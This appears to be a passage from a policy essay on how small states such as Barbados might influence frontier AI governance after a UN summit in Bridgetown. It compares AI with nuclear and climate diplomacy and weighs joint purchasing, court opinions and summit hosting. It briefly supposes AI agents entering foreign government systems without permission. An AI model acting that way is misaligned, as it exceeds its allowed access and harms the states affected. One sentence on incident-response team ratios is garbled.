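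Mottley has good reason to prefer liability to a voluntary fund. In the Paris climate agreement, small islands accepted that the article on loss and damage would not be a basis for compensation, and governments later set up a fund instead. At the closing press conference, she complained that Nepal had received only $20 million from the fund after a disaster. Verum Signal's fact-check *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) found that she had left out another $20 million from the fund, but also that the first payment covered less than 1 per cent of Nepal's estimated recovery needs. Both payments together would cover less than 2 per cent.

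### AI compared with nuclear weapons and climate

Small states had advantages in the earlier campaigns that they only partly have on AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate | Frontier AI | Effect on small states' influence over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | survivors of bombs and tests | people losing homes and land | scattered and hard to identify | hinders |
| Shared threshold | a country has the weapon or doesn't | 1.5°C | none | hinders |
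| Scientific authority | well-understood physics and medicine | a UN panel founded in 1988 | a UN panel in its first year | helps a little |
| Voting forums | General Assembly | General Assembly, but consensus at climate conferences | General Assembly | helps |
| Dependence on the supplier | military protection for some | fuel from many sellers | a few companies | mostly hinders |

The lack of visible victims is probably the biggest handicap for small states trying to lead on AI. A Marshallese delegate could describe what nuclear tests had done to people at home, while Mottley had to discuss a hypothetical bank robbery. Less than three weeks earlier, Barbadian regulators had reported no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*).

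Some victims may be unknown, since a government without a team for responding to computer security incidents might never learn that an AI agent had been inside its systems. Gill cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, which is nearly six for each high-income country and about one for every four low-income countries. Barbados itself is not in the low-income group, since the World Bank classes it as high-income.

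Small islands also have no AI target comparable to the 1.5°C limit on warming. That limit was easy to remember, scientists could measure progress towards it, and it was directly connected to whether Tuvalu stays above water. The nearest equivalent is a limit on the computing power used in training. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above a tenth of that amount. Both thresholds will mean less as algorithms improve, and neither is specifically connected to the risks facing small islands such as Barbados.

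Guterres's answer in Bridgetown was that AI models must not develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Two governments could accept this principle and still disagree about whether any given model meets it. But the islands chose 1.5°C before the UN's climate panel had studied it in detail, so small states needn't wait for scientists to provide a number for AI. They could start with a threshold based on events. For example, any developer whose AI agent entered a foreign computer system without permission would have to tell that country within three days. This rule would fit Guterres's request for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and it would be easy for ministers to explain.

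Small states are better placed on scientific authority in AI than they were at the start of the climate talks. The UN's 40-member panel on AI can have no more than two members of the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese can't dominate it. The day before the summit, the panel warned in its brief on AI capacity that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. Small states can cite such findings without repeating the tests. But they have less access to the underlying evidence, because the company that trained an unreleased model controls the most important facts about it, whereas anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air.

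As with nuclear weapons, a majority of the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice or start treaty negotiations, but the United States can stay away. The countries that do take part, though, can withhold their business from AI companies. Members of the nuclear ban treaty had no such leverage over the nuclear powers because they were never going to buy warheads. Nearly every country buys AI, so an agreement among buyers could set terms that companies must meet to sell to them.

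Small states' dependence on suppliers is mostly a bigger problem in AI than in climate diplomacy. An island that criticises Saudi Arabia at a climate conference can buy the same diesel from someone else. A government that has built its tax system around one company's model will find it slow and expensive to switch, so it may hesitate to vote for something the company dislikes. Open-weight models reduce this problem if they are good enough for the job.

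### What small states could use

Reporters in Bridgetown asked whether small states also need enforceable rules, and whether Barbados would lead the effort. In her reply, Mottley brought up the Climate Vulnerable Forum. Its 77 members make up about 40 per cent of the UN and would have been enough to outvote the 57 countries that opposed the Russian draft on AI governance in November. But they joined the forum over climate and may agree on very little about AI. Barbados's term as the forum's chair is also due to end this year.

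A smaller group may be easier to organise. Leaders of the Caribbean Community have agreed to set up a commission to advise them on a regional approach to AI. Fourteen of the community's members have votes at the UN, and most use English and have similar legal traditions, so they could plausibly use the same contract.

Buying together would give countries much more leverage over AI companies. Suppose one person in a hundred pays $20 a month for an AI model. In Barbados that comes to about $670,000 a year, so little that a company that disliked Mottley's conditions could easily leave. In the Climate Vulnerable Forum's countries, which have about 1.8 billion people, it comes to about $4.3 billion. The real figure would be lower, because far fewer people in the poorest countries could afford the subscription, but a company would have to consider the loss before leaving.

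Barbados has changed standard contracts before. When it restructured its debts in 2018 and 2019, it followed Grenada in adding a clause that lets it postpone payments after a natural disaster. In 2023 the World Bank started offering similar clauses to small states. This didn't require a treaty, because each lender could agree to the wording. But the clause only delays what the borrower owes, so it costs a lender fairly little. A right to stop using a model also costs a seller fairly little, but unlimited liability for what an AI agent does is expensive, and companies will resist it much harder.

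Larger buyers could make this easier. Macron told the summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, up from six governments on the first day. If the European Union adopted such a condition, a Caribbean government could copy it, and a company that had already complied in Europe would have little reason to refuse. This would be useful, but Barbados would be following Europe's terms more than leading.

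A court opinion would let small states act more independently. They could ask the General Assembly to seek the International Court of Justice's opinion on what a country must do to stop companies on its territory from building AI that harms people elsewhere. The judges could draw on a 1949 case about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, in which the court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

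An advisory opinion on AI is less promising than Vanuatu's climate case for two reasons. The judges in that case could interpret a set of climate treaties, and no comparable treaties on frontier AI exist. Vanuatu also waited 28 months for an answer after the Assembly sent its question, and frontier AI could change completely in that time. But the general duty to prevent harm would still apply, so an opinion might last longer than a rule written for today's models. No government seems to have proposed seeking one yet.

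Hosting a meeting is the quickest option, and Barbados has shown that a very small country can do it. A host influences who comes and what they discuss, and one of the roundtables in Bridgetown was about access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. A host has most influence when it uses the closing statement to commit itself to a next step, as Mexico and Austria did before the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Barbados could similarly commit to publishing model contract terms and inviting other governments to adopt them, or to hosting a regional centre that tests AI models in Caribbean languages. Developers in California have little reason to test a medical chatbot in Bajan, the creole spoken in Barbados, so the centre's staff would soon know things that the developers didn't.

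### Safety or capacity-building

People who want AI summits to deal with catastrophic risk have been disappointed before. A petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, complains that the word "safety" disappeared from the titles of later summits. It quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who said of the Paris summit that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also accused the summit of "boosterism".

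Both criticisms predate Bridgetown, which put "safety" back in the title, but a sceptic could still apply them to it. The clearest request in the Call, as Xinhua reports it, is for more spending on AI in developing countries. No frontier company would have to slow down or change a model to satisfy that request, and some would gain customers. Microsoft's Smith told the summit that AI was outpacing safety in some respects, but he also wanted people to adopt it faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells the cloud services on which much of that AI would run.

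Supporters can reply that developing countries won't join a coalition that offers them only restrictions. Zambia recently abstained at the UN over funding for poorer countries to attend talks, which fits that view. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, said in September that small islands should be included from the outset and that access to AI would mean little without the capacity to use it. Mottley went further in Bridgetown, saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people.

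Her argument is right about some kinds of capacity. A laboratory that can test foreign models, or a team that can investigate a break-in, makes a country safer and lets it check companies' claims. A pool of chips for local start-ups may be an excellent investment, but it is development policy. Governments can count the money they spend on such chips as AI safety spending, and the Call's wording, as reported, wouldn't stop them.

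Early reactions suggest that participants took different messages from the summit. Finland, which wants controls on frontier models, was satisfied. Its minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call by Finland and Norway, while her ministry took the main message to be that AI should be well governed and its benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Al Jazeera, in a report republished by the Grenada Chronicle, judged that international regulation still "appears distant" because the United States and China are competing for the lead. In Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), the columnist Robert Chase answered the title's question with "Maybe", then turned to worries "closer to home".

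Gill said that 32 countries had signed Finland and Norway's call by 20 November, up from 20 at its launch, so the coalition was already growing before the Bridgetown summit. If a broad coalition requires capacity-building, the people who care most about frontier risk have so far received only a promise of talks in return. The framework would be much more useful to them if its independent evaluators could examine a model before its release and publish the results if it failed.
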